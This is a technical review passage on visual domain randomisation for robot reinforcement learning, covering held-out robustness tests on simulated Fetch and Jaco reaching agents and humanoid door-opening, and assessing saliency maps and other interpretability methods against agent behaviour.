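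The final policy followed speed commands more accurately than a policy from the same method without the extra inputs. Its average squared error in forward and sideways speed fell from 0.170 to 0.120 on smooth slopes, from 0.387 to 0.162 on rough slopes and from 2.371 to 0.992 on stairs. Turning on stairs got slightly worse, with an error of 0.552 instead of 0.515. (For ground with scattered obstacles, the paper lists exactly the same two errors for the new policy as for smooth slopes, which may be a copying mistake.)

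The new policy's greater accuracy did not make the robot less robust. In 2,000 random pushes of up to 3 metres per second in each direction, the new policy kept the robot upright in over 300 more cases than the old one, although neither had trained with pushes above 1 metre per second. It also did better with heavy loads outside the training range. Some simplified versions of the method, such as one that did not shrink uncertain predictions, learned about as well and had similar scores under familiar conditions, but fell more often under these loads. Xiao and colleagues also tested a real robot walking on a flat floor, on grass, with a 3-kilogram load and under two kinds of disturbance. The new policy followed the commanded speed more closely in all five situations, with ten trials of each.

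## Which changes can randomised agents withstand?

A trial on a real robot changes the light, the camera and the physics together, so it is hard to tell which change made an agent fail. In a simulator, the tester can change one thing at a time. If the agent never trained with that change, the trial is a held-out test.

Zhao and colleagues express the idea as a formula. Write $\eta_p(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ when its environments come from the distribution $p$. Training looks for the policy $\pi^*$ that does best under the training distribution $p_{tr}$. The held-out score is the return of that same policy under a different distribution $p_{te}$:

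$$\eta_{p_{te}}(\pi^*)\quad\text{where}\quad \pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\eta_{p_{tr}}(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad p_{te}\neq p_{tr}$$

A milder test draws new environments from $p_{tr}$ itself. It detects an agent that has memorised its training episodes, but it doesn't measure how the agent performs when the real world lies outside the ranges used in training. Zhao and colleagues evaluated several reinforcement learning methods on simulated control tasks and found that training return was a poor predictor of performance on either kind of test. Algorithms and network designs chosen by their training return were the wrong ones for new conditions.

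Dai and colleagues ran one of the most detailed sets of held-out tests for visual randomisation. They published the journal version in *Neurocomputing* in 2022, but the numbers below come from the revised preprint of February 2020. Their networks are small by current standards, and they ran all the tests in simulation.

### Forty agents and two arms

The task is to move the tip of a simulated robot arm to a target that appears somewhere new in each episode. One arm, a Fetch, has seven joints. Its target lies in a 21 by 31 centimetre area on a table, and the agent moves the gripper directly, by up to 5 centimetres per step along each axis. The other arm, a Jaco, has six working joints. Its target can float anywhere in a 40-centimetre cube beside the base, and the agent sets the speed of each joint. The Jaco task is harder because the agent has to work in three dimensions from a single camera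 and learn which combination of joint movements brings the hand closer. The Jaco also looks much the same all over, so its pose is hard to make out in an image.

Every agent receives one 64 by 64 pixel colour image per timestep. Half also receive proprioception, the robot's own readings of its joint positions, angles and velocities. None receives the target's coordinates, so agents with proprioception only have to find the target in the image, while those without it also have to find the arm.

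Dai and colleagues trained eight kinds of agent, covering every combination of two robot arms, with or without visual randomisation, and with or without proprioception. They trained each kind five times from different random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the random events of training, for a total of 40 agents. Every agent had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer, a recurrent layer, and outputs for the policy and the value function. They trained each agent with PPO for up to about 20 million timesteps, which took a day on one graphics card. The agent received a reward of 1 for coming within 10 centimetres of the target and nothing otherwise.

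For the randomised agents, the simulator drew new colours, textures and colour gradients for the arm, table, floor and background at the start of every episode and again at every timestep. The red target's appearance, the camera, the lighting and the physics stayed fixed, no surface was reflective, and the scene never contained a second object. Dai and colleagues left these things unchanged because they wanted to know how agents handle changes they weren't trained on. They acknowledge that the simplest way to make an agent robust to a change is to train it on that change.

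Each test placed the target at one position in a fixed grid, with 80 positions for the Fetch and 250 for the Jaco, and the agent had 20 timesteps, or three seconds, to reach it. The short limit reduces lucky hits, but the tolerance of 10 centimetres is generous for the Fetch. A Fetch gripper resting at the centre of its target area would be within 10 centimetres of about 48% of that area, ignoring the gripper's height above the table. A Jaco hand at the centre of its target cube would be within 10 centimetres of only about 6.5% of the cube. A score of 0.5 is therefore much better evidence of skill on the Jaco than on the Fetch.

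### The tests and their results

Dai and colleagues first tested every agent on the simulator's plain default visuals. They then made one change at a time:

- **Yellow sphere.** A second ball appears, equal to the target in size and shape. Yellow on a screen is red plus green, so an agent that looks only at the red channel of the image will respond to it.
- **Red cube.** The extra object has the target's colour but a different shape.
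- **Dim light.** The illumination of the whole scene drops.
- **Noise.** Random values, drawn from the Gaussian distribution $\mathcal{N}(0,0.25)$, disturb the image.
- **Reflection.** The table (for the Fetch) or the floor (for the Jaco) becomes reflective, so that a mirror image of the robot appears in it.
- **Camera shift.** The camera moves 20 centimetres sideways.
- **Invisible robot.** The arm becomes transparent. No real robot does this, but the test reveals whether an agent needs to see its own arm.

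The table gives the success rates of three of the four kinds of Jaco agent, averaged over the five seeds.

| Change | Standard, with proprioception | Randomised, with proprioception | Randomised, without proprioception |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.650 |
| Yellow sphere | 0.451 | 0.987 | 0.640 |
| Red cube | 0.258 | 0.970 | 0.636 |
| Dim light | 0.587 | 0.442 | 0.473 |
| Noise | 0.478 | 0.896 | 0.575 |
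| Reflective floor | 0.618 | 0.946 | 0.429 |
| Camera shift | 0.399 | 0.356 | 0.141 |
| Invisible robot | 0.001 | 0.916 | 0.007 |

The fairest comparison is between the standard and randomised agents with proprioception, because both are almost perfect on the plain visuals. The extra objects ruined the standard agents' performance but hardly affected the randomised ones, although neither had seen a second object in training. Randomisation evidently helped with more than the properties it varied. This is probably because random surfaces often contain patches of red or yellow, so a randomised agent that moved towards anything reddish would have failed in training. The standard agents saw only one red thing in training, so a crude colour detector was enough. Standard Jaco agents without proprioception did no better with the red cube, which cut their success rate by more than 70%.

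On the Fetch, the yellow sphere had little effect on any agent. The red cube impaired the agents with proprioception more than those without, and the randomised ones performed slightly better. Dai and colleagues infer that an agent given its own pose can succeed in training with a simple detector for red, whereas an agent that has to find its arm in the image learns something a little more sophisticated.

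The clearest gain on the Fetch came from the reflective table. Randomised agents reached the target in 97% to 99% of trials and standard agents in 45% to 57%. To an agent that has seen thousands of random tabletops, a reflection is perhaps just another pattern. (The standard agents' scores are close to the 48% that a motionless gripper could achieve by luck, but a confused Fetch agent does not automatically score that well. With the arm invisible, success fell to almost nothing.)

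### Dim light and a moved camera

Under some changes, the randomised Jaco agents scored lower than the standard ones. In dim light, the standard agents scored 0.87 without proprioception and 0.59 with it, while the randomised agents scored 0.47 and 0.44. With the camera moved, the standard agents scored 0.39 without proprioception and 0.40 with it, while the randomised agents scored 0.14 and 0.36.

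Some of this reflects a weaker starting point, since the randomised agents without proprioception succeeded in only 65% of trials before anything changed. Dai and colleagues warn that comparing different agents is not straightforward for this reason, and that the change in a single agent's score is more informative. By that measure, the randomised agents without proprioception kept 73% of their usual success under dim light and 22% with the camera moved. The standard agents without proprioception kept about 87% and 39%, so the standard agents were still more robust. Among agents with proprioception, the difference under camera shift is about as large as the reported uncertainty, so it does not show that either kind is more robust. The difference under dim light is harder to attribute to chance.

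Dai and colleagues do not explain why dim light hurt the randomised agents so much. The target was the only surface whose colour never varied in training, so the agents may have learned to rely on its exact shade of red, which dim light changes. If so, randomising everything except the target made the agents more sensitive to changes in the target. Training agents with slight variations in the target's colour could test this.

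The camera result is less puzzling, because the camera never moved in training. If an agent learned to turn positions in the image directly into movements, moving the camera 20 centimetres could shift its aim by up to 20 centimetres, twice the task's tolerance.

The Fetch results again differed. Dim light lowered the scores of all Fetch agents, and the drop was smaller with proprioception but not with randomisation. Moving the camera lowered all their scores sharply, though somewhat less for the randomised agents.

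Dai and colleagues conclude in their discussion that randomised agents were "nearly always more robust than agents trained without", which overstates their results. The claim holds for the Jaco agents with proprioception on five of the seven changes, and for the Fetch agents with the reflective table. It fails for the Jaco agents under dim light or with a moved camera, two of the changes that a real robot is most likely to meet. The discussion also says, more carefully, that randomised agents coped with local changes and varied more in their response to global ones. Noise and reflections are exceptions, because they alter much of the image and the randomised Jaco agents with proprioception still coped well. The data better support a summary elsewhere in the paper, that the tests give no single clear result beyond the general value of randomisation and of combining several senses.

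### The invisible arm

Almost every agent failed when its arm became transparent. Agents without proprioception could locate the arm only by sight. The standard Jaco agents with proprioception also failed, scoring 0.001, even though their joint readings were still exact and gave all the information they needed about the arm's position. They had apparently learned to rely on seeing the arm.

The randomised Jaco agents with proprioception scored 0.916. Dai and colleagues conclude that these agents relied almost exclusively on their joint readings to locate the arm, and used the camera only to locate the target. This fits their training, in which the arm's colour changed at every timestep, making its image an unreliable cue, while the joint readings were noiseless and consistent. Needing the image only to find the target may also explain why these agents tolerated noise and reflections so well.

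By contrast, all the Fetch agents failed with the arm invisible, even those that had both randomisation and proprioception. The Fetch arm fills a large part of the image, so removing it makes the scene look very different from those in training, and Dai and colleagues could not rule out that this alone caused the failure. An agent given a useful input will not necessarily use it, and whether randomisation encourages it to do so seems to depend on the robot and the task.

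### Overfitting to random colours

The randomised Jaco agents without proprioception were nearly perfect when tested on randomised visuals, but reached only 65% of the targets on the simulator's plain visuals. This result is surprising because the plain scene has fewer colours and no distracting textures, and practitioners usually assume that such a scene is just one of the many that randomisation can produce. Dai and colleagues describe the result as a form of overfitting, in which the agent has adapted too closely to the random visuals.

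Dai and colleagues first considered whether flicker caused the gap. In training, all the colours changed at every timestep, while in the plain simulator they stay the same. An agent might have learned to depend on the changes, for instance by treating whatever keeps its colour from one image to the next as the target. To check this, the researchers trained more agents whose visuals changed only at the start of each episode. The gap remained the same, so the flicker was not the cause.

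Agents with proprioception showed no such gap, scoring 0.991 on the plain visuals. They had to find the same target with the same kind of camera, so the difficulty for the agents without joint readings was probably in seeing the arm. In a randomised scene, the parts of the arm usually contrast in colour with one another or with the floor, which shows how the arm is bent. The plain Jaco has a nearly uniform colour and offers fewer of these contrasts. Randomisation could in principle produce such an arm, but only very rarely, and handling a rare scene badly has little effect on an objective that averages over all scenes. This explanation is a conjecture, as Dai and colleagues leave the question for further work.

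Results also varied across the five seeds. The best agent of this kind reached about 80% of the targets on plain visuals, compared with an average of 65%, so agents trained in the same way can have quite different weaknesses. Trainers could add plain scenes to the training, but this would fix only a weakness they already knew about.

### How much does the position of the cube matter?

The randomised agents' high score with the red cube may be misleading, because the extra object always stood in the same place in the tests above. Dai and colleagues also tested the best of the five seeds for each kind of agent with the object in nine different positions on the table or the floor. The next table compares the two sets of results for the same three kinds of Jaco agent.

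| Jaco agent | Sphere, one position | Sphere, nine positions | Cube, one position | Cube, nine positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with proprioception | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Randomised, with proprioception | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| Randomised, without proprioception | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

The randomised agent with proprioception dropped from 0.97 to 0.46 with the cube in nine positions. Dai and colleagues write that the extra object's position has a relatively small effect, which is true of the yellow sphere but not of the cube. They do not discuss the difference between their two sets of figures.

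The cube's position is the likely reason for the lower score in the test with nine positions. The choice of agents can't explain it, because that test uses only the best seed, which should score higher than the five-seed average used in the test with one position. If the original position was one of the nine and the agent again scored 0.97 there, its average at the other eight was only about 0.40. An agent that had learned to tell a ball from a cube should have succeeded at most positions. This one may have learned something narrower, such as ignoring red objects in places where the target seldom appears. The standard agents did badly at the original position, so their scores had much less room to drop.

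The two sets of results may also come from different versions of the agents or the test. Another small mismatch in the paper raises this possibility. According to the text, randomised Jaco agents without proprioception reached 15 of 250 targets (6%) when the arm was invisible, but the average in the main results is 0.7%. Even if one of the five seeds reached those 15 targets and the other four reached none, the average would be 1.2%.

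Until someone repeats the test, it is safer to rely on the lower figure. By that measure, the randomised agents still have a real advantage on the Jaco, scoring 0.46 against 0.20 with proprioception and 0.41 against 0.18 without. Their advantage on the Fetch is small. With the cube in nine positions, they scored 0.49 and 0.50 and the standard agents 0.35 and 0.44, with uncertainties of around 0.1. A second red object was still a serious problem for every agent in the study. The agents whose saliency maps highlight the cube are not always the ones it misleads, so the maps do not reliably show which agents are vulnerable to it.

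### Newer robots and richer scenes

In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) tested visual randomisation on a much harder task. Using a colour camera on its body, a humanoid robot had to find a door handle, open the door and walk through. The researchers first used PPO to train a teacher that received information no real robot would have, such as the exact position of the handle. They then trained a student, which had only the camera and proprioception, to imitate the teacher. Finally, they improved the student with reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding success.

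The simulator varied the doors' physical properties, including their size, handle position and hinge resistance. It also randomly chose realistic materials for every surface and lit the scene with one of 5,233 panoramic images, which imitate different places and times of day. Xue and colleagues then removed parts of the visual randomisation and tested each version on doors with textures not used in training. The table gives the success rate in per cent over 120 trials for each type of door.

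| Surfaces in training | Varied lighting | Push, with lever | Pull, with lever | Push bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | no | 10.8 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Random solid colours | yes | 67.5 | 65.8 | 70.0 |
| 10% of the textures | no | 58.3 | 50.8 | 76.7 |
| 10% of the textures | yes | 79.2 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| All textures | no | 73.3 | 55.8 | 76.7 |
| All textures | yes | 85.8 | 80.8 | 85.0 |

Without visual randomisation, the robot hardly ever got through the door. Solid colours with varied lighting, similar to what Tobin and colleagues used in 2017, raised the success rate to about two thirds. Realistic textures raised it further, but with diminishing returns. When the lighting varied, using all the textures instead of a tenth of them added between 3 and 8 percentage points, which could be chance for any single type of door. Varied lighting helped most with pulling a door open, the longest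 and hardest of the three tasks, where it added 25 points or more.

These agents faced an easier kind of test than Dai and colleagues' agents did. The test textures were new, but textures had varied throughout training. None of these tests added a second handle to the door or moved the camera by 20 centimetres. In a stricter test, on real doors that it had never seen, the fully randomised policy succeeded in 83% of its attempts, compared with 80% for expert operators who controlled the same robot remotely and 60% for inexperienced ones. Xue and colleagues report the effect of each kind of randomisation only for the simulated doors, so we do not know how much of the 83% success rate depends on the richer textures.

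The students' robustness came from the final stage of training as well as randomisation. Their success in simulation had stalled at 50% to 70% before this stage, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 81% and 86%. The students also learned to keep the handle in view, which the teacher had never needed to do because it always had access to the handle's position.

*VLK* (2026) includes a small experiment on lighting and camera position, the two weak points of the randomised Jaco agents. A simulated humanoid had to walk through a laboratory while both varied. It succeeded in 41% of trials when trained without visual randomisation, 48% when trained with a varied camera position, 87% with varied lighting and 90% with both. Training on varied lighting therefore removed most of the weakness to lighting, and helped more than varying the camera position. Jin and colleagues found the reverse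 for real robot arms, perhaps because the tests differed, or because an arm that has to grasp something needs a more exact sense of position than a robot that walks.

Recent training recipes commonly vary what Dai and colleagues held fixed. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a recipe that draws from 920 lighting conditions and 957 textures, and adds blur and colour changes to the images. It first matches the simulated camera's position to the real camera's, by hand where necessary, then varies the position and focal length only slightly. This prepares the agent for small calibration errors and knocks, but not for a camera mounted somewhere else.

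Robot policies other than randomised reinforcement learning agents also commonly depend on the camera. *RoboLab* (2026) is a simulated benchmark for generalist policies, which carry out many different manipulation tasks. Their success rate stayed between 90% and 100% under moving shadows, shifts in colour temperature and 500-fold changes in brightness. To assess the effect of moving the cameras, *RoboLab* estimates which displacements were likely given that a trial had succeeded. If displacement made no difference, successful trials would include large and small displacements in the proportions tested. Instead, for every policy, successes clustered tightly around zero displacement of the camera on the robot's wrist. The policies tolerated movements of the external camera better.

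## What do randomised agents look at?

When a red cube makes an agent miss its target, the test result does not show which parts of the image the agent was responding to. Saliency maps, which mark the most influential parts of the input, seem to answer this directly. Dai and colleagues made such maps for their reaching agents in three ways. These methods can give quite different pictures for the same network and image, so it matters how each one works.

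### Three kinds of saliency map

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) starts from the network's filters. For each filter $k$, a convolutional layer produces a grid of responses $A^k$, with $h$ rows and $w$ columns. Grad-CAM calculates how much the output would rise if the filter's responses rose slightly, averages this over the grid, and uses the result as the filter's weight:

$$\omega_k^c=\frac{1}{hw}\sum_{m,n}\frac{\partial F_c(x)}{\partial A^k_{m,n}},\qquad S^c_{m,n}=\max\left(\sum_k\omega_k^c A^k_{m,n},\,0\right)$$

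Here $x$ is the image and $F_c$ is the network's score for action $c$. Grad-CAM was designed for image classifiers, where $c$ would be a class such as "dog". The map $S^c$ is bright wherever the filters that favour the action respond strongly. It discards negative totals, so it does not show evidence against the action. Dai and colleagues made one map per action and often could not tell what the maps meant.

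Integrated gradients works on the pixels themselves. The simplest pixel map uses the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, but a gradient can be zero even when a pixel matters a great deal. Suppose an output rises with a pixel's brightness until the brightness reaches 1 and then stays flat. At a brightness of 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would fall if the pixel went dark. Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline image $x^{base}$, changing it gradually into the real image, and adding up the gradients along the way:

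$$S_n=(x_n-x_n^{base})\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x^{base}+\alpha(x-x^{base})\big)}{\partial x_n}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0 and a slope of 1, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the pixel's saliency is $2\times 0.5=1$. This equals the rise in the output between the baseline and the real image. With many pixels, the saliency values add up to the total change in the output.

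The third method, occlusion, needs no gradients. A program covers one small patch of the image, runs the network again and measures how far the outputs have moved:

$$S_{m,n}=\left\|F(x)-F(x^{occ}_{m,n})\right\|_2$$

where $x^{occ}_{m,n}$ is the image with a patch over position $(m,n)$, $F$ is now the list of scores for all actions, and the bars stand for the ordinary straight-line distance. Repeating this at every position gives the map.

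Take an invented agent that gives a score to each of three moves and makes the one with the highest score.

| What the patch covers | Left | Stay | Right | Saliency | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 | 2 | – | left |
| Bare table | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | left |
| Target | 0 | 1 | 6 | 5 | right |
| Gripper | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | left |
| Red cube | 2.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 1 | right |

The target's saliency is $\sqrt{(-3)^2+0^2+4^2}=5$. The gripper is twice as salient as the cube, but covering the gripper only makes the agent favour the same move more strongly, whereas covering the cube changes the move. A large change in the scores may therefore affect behaviour less than a small one.

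### What to put in the patch

The result also depends on what the patch contains. Early versions of the method used a grey square, which a network could mistake for part of a grey object, so later researchers blurred the patch instead. Dai and colleagues found that some of their agents mistook the blur for the target, so they used a patch from an average image.

The average image is the mean of many frames from ordinary test episodes. Each patch, a circle with a radius of 5 pixels, came from the same place in the average image, so it showed roughly what usually appears there. The average image also worked better than a black one as the baseline for integrated gradients. With a black baseline, the factor $x_n-x_n^{base}$ is zero for every black pixel, so these pixels get no saliency however much the network relies on them.

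Dai and colleagues used occlusion alone for the rest of their analysis because its maps seemed the easiest to interpret. This judgement by eye could favour a method whose maps merely match what the researcher expects. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a more objective check. A researcher replaces the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and makes a new map each time. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned.

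### Grippers, targets and cubes

On the Fetch, the maps suggest that three of the four kinds of agent located their arm from the image of the gripper. These include the standard agent with proprioception, even though it had exact joint readings. In a simulator that never changes, the image of the arm is as reliable as the joint readings, so training does not favour the readings. The exception was the randomised agent with proprioception, whose map did not mark the gripper.

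The saliency maps of the standard Fetch agents also highlighted the extra objects, the yellow sphere and the red cube. The randomised agents' maps highlighted neither object, except for the agent with proprioception, whose map highlighted the cube.

The Jaco maps resembled one another more. For every agent, the target was highly salient and most of the image was not. The standard agent without proprioception also responded to the area around the base of its arm. The randomised agent without proprioception could only locate its arm by sight, but the saliency near the arm was so faint that at first there seemed to be none. Dai and colleagues give this as an example of how subjective such maps are, and a reader who didn't know that the agent needed to see its arm could easily have missed the saliency there.

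These maps fit the idea that randomisation teaches agents to respond to fewer, more relevant things, but they often don't match the agents' behaviour. The table compares the maps with success rates when a red cube was in the scene. Without the cube, all four kinds of agent succeeded in at least 98% of trials.

| Agent | Saliency on the cube | Success, five seeds, one cube position | Success, best seed, nine cube positions |
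|---|---|---|---|
| Jaco, standard, without proprioception | strong | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Jaco, standard, with proprioception | slight | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Fetch, randomised, without proprioception | none visible | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Fetch, randomised, with proprioception | visible | 0.96 | 0.49 |

The two standard Jaco agents had very different maps, yet the cube cut the success of both by more than 70%. On the Fetch, the agent with a visible response to the cube did slightly better than the one without. Part of this mismatch could come from comparing different agents, because the maps come from the best seed of each kind while the first column of success rates averages over five seeds. The last column uses only the best seeds, and there the two Fetch agents are about equally vulnerable. With either column, one could not have predicted from the maps which agent the cube would mislead.

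The invisible-arm test gives two more cases. The map of the randomised Fetch agent with proprioception did not mark the gripper, but such agents reached the target in only 2% of trials when the arm was transparent. The standard Jaco agents with proprioception also failed almost every time, although their map showed little saliency away from the target. One possible reason is that a scene without an arm looks unfamiliar. Another is that an occlusion patch hides only a small part of the arm at a time. If an agent can work out the arm's position from any of several parts, covering one changes little, but making the whole arm transparent hides them all.

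### Testing a map by changing the scene

Researchers who use saliency maps have rarely checked them against behaviour. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about reinforcement learning agents from 11 papers, all based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims were explanations of what the agent had learned, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver in a game as an enemy.

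Atrey and colleagues propose stating claims based on saliency maps in a fixed form: object X is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise Y, which leads it to behave in way Z. A researcher can then change the game itself and check whether the saliency and the behaviour change as predicted. The altered game still produces a normal picture, whereas covering or blurring pixels produces one that could never occur in play.

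Atrey and colleagues tried this on agents that played two Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A well-known claim is that trained agents aim for a gap, or tunnel, in the wall. The tunnel was highly salient, but when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways to move it, its saliency became weaker on the left and stronger on the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The agent's response apparently depended on the tunnel's position, so the agent had not learned to aim for tunnels in general.

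In the second game, Amidar, the player moves through a maze and avoids enemies. The score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways, for example by fixing it or replacing it with random numbers. The alterations reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, so the agent did use the score. But the score's saliency hardly changed, and differences in saliency correlated only weakly with differences in reward (between 0.04 and 0.27), so a person could not have told from the saliency maps which alteration was harmful.

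While watching the maps, Atrey and colleagues also formed the impression that enemies became more salient as they approached the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames did not support this, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect on their saliency. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses, which experiments must then test. The agents in these tests had no memory. Atrey and colleagues warn that making repeated changes during an episode would work less well for recurrent agents, which can carry the effects of one change into the next. Dai and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their changes, such as an extra object or an invisible arm, last the whole episode.

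A map that looks sensible to a person is not a sign of robustness either. *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026) compares robot policies that learned by imitating demonstrations. In its examples, the maps of a policy without access to earlier observations matched human intuition best. The maps of two policies that used earlier observations often marked details a person would consider trivial, but these policies coped better with changed backgrounds.

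*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes most earlier use of saliency maps on deep reinforcement learning agents as exploratory, and instead measures how the maps change during training. It cites a 2021 study of Atari agents trained with PPO, in which scores improved as the salient areas became more like the places where human players look. This result concerns skill at a familiar game and does not show that such agents cope better with changed conditions.

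### Pictures that excite a filter

Saliency maps show which parts of a given image matter. Activation maximisation instead creates an image that makes a chosen filter respond as strongly as possible. The program starts from random pixels, calculates how each pixel affects the filter's average response $L$, and changes the image to increase it:

$$x\leftarrow x+0.1\,\frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_2}$$

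Dai and colleagues repeated this step 20 times for each filter. Before each step they slightly resized, shifted and blurred the image, because otherwise the method tends to produce fine patterns that activate the filter but don't resemble anything in the simulator. After each step they brought any out-of-range pixel values back into range.

In the first convolutional layer, the standard agents' filters gave simple, colourful images, while most of the randomised agents' filters gave higher-contrast, edge-like patterns. This makes sense because the colours around the target varied at random in training, but edges between surfaces remained informative. In the second layer, many of the randomised agents' images looked like the red target surrounded by blue-green. This happened with both robots, so the green floor in the Jaco scene was probably not the cause. Standard Fetch agents had many plain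 red filters in this layer, which fits the earlier evidence that a crude red detector was enough for them. Standard Jaco agents had more structured filters, perhaps because their task was harder.

The images for outputs deeper in the network were mostly impossible to interpret. Dai and colleagues thought some of the images for the Fetch's actions reflected the importance of its base and elbow joints. This is doubtful, because their Fetch agents moved the gripper along three axes rather than controlling individual joints.

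The randomised Jaco agent with proprioception stood out because it had several first-layer filters that seemed dead, and second-layer filters that did not respond to any recognisable pattern. Activation maximisation produced an almost black image for one first-layer filter, but when Dai and colleagues disabled that filter, success fell from 81% to 72%. The method can therefore fail to reveal what an important filter does, and a blank image is not evidence that the filter can be removed safely. The 81% starting figure is puzzling, because agents of this kind averaged 99% on plain visuals. It may come from a test with noisy images, which the ablation experiments also included.

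Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, had even less success with the method. Their agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. Beyond the first layer, activation maximisation produced only shapeless clouds of colour. They varied the procedure, added noise to the game's images and retrained the agent with randomly generated artwork, but none of this helped. They attributed the failure to the agent's ability to recognise objects from small groups of pixels, a shortcut that works on the game's own images but gives unpredictable results on the artificial images the method creates. Searching real game frames for the patches that most strongly activated each feature worked better.

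### Do varied environments make agents easier to interpret?

Hilton and colleagues used these patches and integrated gradients to identify what the agent responded to. They applied integrated gradients to the third of five convolutional layers rather than to the pixels, and grouped the results into a few features. Some features responded to coins, others to circular saws or to enemies moving left. The display also helped them explain mistakes. In one case, the agent's estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% because it mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

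Hilton and colleagues checked these interpretations by editing the network's weights so that later layers no longer received a given feature. Removing the saw feature raised the share of levels lost to saws from 0.37% to 12.76% and hardly changed losses to other causes. This is much stronger evidence than a saliency map alone, because it shows that the feature affects the predicted behaviour and little else. However, the original agent lost 32.2% of levels to saws when they were made completely invisible, so the edited agent must have had another way of detecting them, which the interpretation had missed.

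CoinRun generates its levels at random. When Hilton and colleagues instead trained an agent on only 100 fixed levels, they could hardly interpret its features, many of which responded to irrelevant background objects. They propose a diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features usually arise if and only if training is varied enough. The kind of variety also matters. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, so it should produce clear features for objects, but not necessarily for colours or textures.

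They tested this by training 14 agents, two for each of seven different numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged what share of each agent's features made sense, without being told how many levels it had trained on. The table gives averages calculated from their results.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
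| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on, so they differed in how well they generalised. Over most of the range, interpretability rose with success on new levels. Below 1,000 training levels, however, agents trained on more levels generalised better without becoming more interpretable. The ratings were rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

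If visual randomisation that makes agents more robust also makes them easier to understand, varied colours and textures should lead to clearer low-level features. The edge-like filters of Dai and colleagues' randomised agents partly support this, although nobody rated those filters without knowing how the agents had been trained. The randomised Jaco agent with proprioception is evidence against it, because its filters were the hardest to interpret, even though agents of this kind withstood most of the held-out tests better than any other Jaco agents.

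### Using saliency maps in training

If a saliency map can show what an agent relies on, trainers might also use it to influence what the agent learns. An early example is *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, it trains the network to predict an image's saliency map from an altered version of the image. This encourages the network to track the same relevant areas when the image's appearance changes.

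*XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines saliency maps with visual randomisation. Its method, XFD, trains a small two-wheeled robot to drive around a model town. The researchers first train a randomised agent, the teacher, and then leave it unchanged. For each camera image, the DeepLIFT method compares the teacher's response to that image with its response to a reference input, and traces the difference back to the pixels. This gives a map $\mathcal{A}$ with values from 0 to 1, which are high for pixels that strongly affect the teacher's steering.

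A second agent, the student, then learns by reinforcement learning on altered images. A Fourier transform splits each image into wave patterns, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). XFD changes the amplitudes at random, which mainly affects lighting, contrast and texture, and keeps the phases, which preserve most of the scene's geometry. It then blends the changed image $I^F$ with the original $I$:

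$$\tilde{I}=I+(1-\mathcal{A})\odot(I^F-I)$$

where $\odot$ means that the program multiplies the values pixel by pixel. A pixel with a saliency of 0.9 undergoes only a tenth of the change, and one with a saliency of 0.1 undergoes nine tenths. The areas the teacher uses therefore stay almost intact, while the rest of the image varies strongly. The changes begin only after the student has learned basic driving, and then grow gradually. Further terms in the training objective keep the student's actions close to the teacher's and penalise it if its own saliency map departs from the teacher's.

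Yao and colleagues trained a standard agent, a randomised agent (also the teacher) and an XFD agent on one simulated track, then tested them on two real tracks without further training. There were ten runs for each task and track, and a run ended early if the robot left its lane or hit an obstacle. The table gives the average distance travelled, but the paper does not state the unit.

| Task | Standard | Randomised | XFD |
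|---|---|---|---|
| Following the lane, first track | 1.37 | 4.06 | 10.26 |
| Following the lane, second track | 0.77 | 2.91 | 9.63 |
| Avoiding obstacles, first track | 1.42 | 2.77 | 9.95 |
| Avoiding obstacles, second track | 0.98 | 2.85 | 9.77 |

On average, the XFD agent drove about three times as far as the randomised agent in the real world. In simulation its advantage was much smaller, at 11% for following the lane and 16% for avoiding obstacles. On one simulated track all three agents covered similar distances, but the XFD agent strayed about twice as far from the centre of its lane as the other two.

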